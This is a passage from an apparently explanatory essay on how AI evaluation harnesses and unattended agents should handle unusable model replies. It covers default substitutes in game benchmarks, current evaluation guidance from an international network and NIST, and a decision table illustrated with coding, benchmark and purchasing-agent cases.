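"The model returned an unusable reply on 12.0% of first attempts, and 4.0% of decisions still had no usable reply after two retries. The harness entered DEFECT for those 40 decisions. The cooperation rate was 67.2% as recorded and 70.0% among valid decisions. Depending on the missing choices, the rate across all decisions could be from 67.2% to 71.2%."

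Here the treatment hardly matters, as a reader can see at once. Hirota and colleagues made a similar check on the estimates their harness carried forward. One of their charts marks each trial in which more than 5% of responses were fallbacks.

In games between models, removing the substituted moves may not be enough, because they also affected the opponents. Using only valid games, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a correlation of −0.36 between prediction and bluffing ratings for four models. The original ratings for the same models, which included games against models that had mostly failed to answer, give −0.98. An evaluation of this kind should therefore include an analysis that excludes the affected games.

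Readers should also know the rule for leaving data out. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a correlation of +0.04 between the bluffing ratings and the Prisoner's Dilemma ratings when they required at least half of a model's moves to be valid, and −0.39 when they used a looser rule for individual games. Both figures come from only five models, so neither is reliable, but readers who saw just one of them would not have known how much the result depended on the rule.

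### What current guidance covers

Official guidance covers logging much better than it covers defaults. The most relevant document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, and to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings. It recommends small trial runs before the full evaluation. It also recommends that evaluators check the transcripts of failed runs for problems such as formatting errors or subtle refusals, and sort the failures into categories.

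An evaluator who followed this advice would probably notice a harness that was inventing moves. But the guidance contains no rule for scoring an unusable reply, and no recommendation to mark substituted actions or to publish results with and without them. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, although the network says its practices apply to many of them.

The right rule for refusals also depends on what the test measures. For tests of the most a model can do, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows evaluators to adjust prompts between runs to reduce refusals, as long as they document each change. But in a test of whether the model declines harmful requests, the same adjustments would remove the behavior being tested.

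For agents, the network refers readers to several other documents, including a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers language models and agents, in three sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. A rule on unusable replies would fit best in the last section, and NIST asked readers to point out important practices that were missing.

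The network also refers to work on agent benchmarks by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, who count breaking a specified format as a true failure. That rule is at least clear. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect explains the settings for retries after a refusal and nudges after a reply without a tool call. These settings can change a result, so an evaluator who uses Inspect should publish them with the score.

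Guidance for agents in everyday use is less developed. In a NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage. A company that leaves an agent running overnight will therefore have to write most of its own rules.

### Choosing a default from four facts

Before choosing a default, the builder should separate refusals and questions from unusable replies as far as the harness can, because a refusal or question is already a decision and doesn't need a default in its place. For the remaining cases, the choice depends mostly on four questions.

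| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the environment change while the harness waits? | Work out how many retries fit before the deadline, and prepare an action for when they run out | Retry a few times, then stop |
| Can someone undo the action the default would take? | The harness may take it, with a clear log entry | The harness takes it only if a person approved that exact rule in advance |
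| Is someone watching? | Show the failure and let the person decide | Stop the work that depends on the missing action, send an alert, and let unrelated work continue |
| Is the run a measurement? | Fix the default before the run, use it for every model and publish it | Choose whatever is likely to do the least harm |

The answers can conflict when a deadline favors acting but the action can't be undone. Waiting is usually better, because a missed deadline tends to lose one opportunity and a wrong action can do much more harm. But waiting can also have permanent effects, so the builder should check whether those can be undone too. If both acting and waiting could do lasting damage, a person needs to weigh them before the agent starts, since the harness can't do it when the failure happens.

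When a coding agent fixes a bug while its user watches, the files don't change while the harness waits, and the run isn't a measurement. Version control keeps earlier copies of every file, so the user can undo an edit. The harness can therefore repair a call that has only one possible reading, retry others with a precise error message, and after three failed attempts end the turn with the reason on screen. If a malformed command could have effects that version control can't reverse, such as deleting a database, the harness should always send it back to the model, even when the repair looks obvious. If the user leaves the agent running overnight, the harness also needs a way to alert them.

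A game benchmark needs a different default. Suppose two models play a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A delay or a bad move does no lasting harm, but the run is meant to measure how the models play. The evaluator should first do a small trial run and raise the token limit until truncated replies are rare. In the main run, the harness can repeat the identical request a fixed number of times and, if every attempt fails, record the game as unfinished without inventing a move.

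This works only if failures are rare. A game has 30 moves, so if 0.1% of moves are still unusable after the retries, about 97% of games will finish. At 1%, only 74% will, and these may be the games that required the least thought. It is then better to fix the cause, or else to continue with a marked substitute move and publish the results under both treatments. A tournament needs forfeits, because if it dropped unfinished games, a losing player could avoid defeat by returning nothing. The warning thresholds from the MindGames competition are a reasonable first check on whether forfeits are dominating the ranking.

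An unattended purchasing agent is the hardest of the three cases because prices and stock change while the harness waits, a payment may be hard to reverse, and nobody is watching. Suppose the agent orders supplies at night, and the supplier's discount ends at midnight. The default should be to retry while there is time, then buy nothing and send an alert. Repeating the last action could place the same order twice. Repairing an order is also risky. A quantity written as "1.000" means one in the United States and one thousand in Germany, so the harness should return an order like this to the model. If the connection drops after an order is sent, the harness should check the supplier's list of orders before trying again.

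Losing a discount is much better than making a wrong purchase. For a clinic running out of insulin, though, buying nothing could be much worse than buying too much. The manager could approve a standing order in advance, for example one week's usual quantity from the usual supplier, below a fixed price and only when less than three days' stock remains. The log should list the order as the harness's purchase. The harness should not place the order after a refusal, because the model may have declined for a good reason, such as an invoice that looked fraudulent.

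Before the agent handles real money, the manager can connect it to a scripted provider that returns only empty replies and to a copy of the supplier's website. The agent should send no order when there is plenty of stock, and exactly one standing order when two days' stock is left. In both cases, the alert should reach someone's phone.
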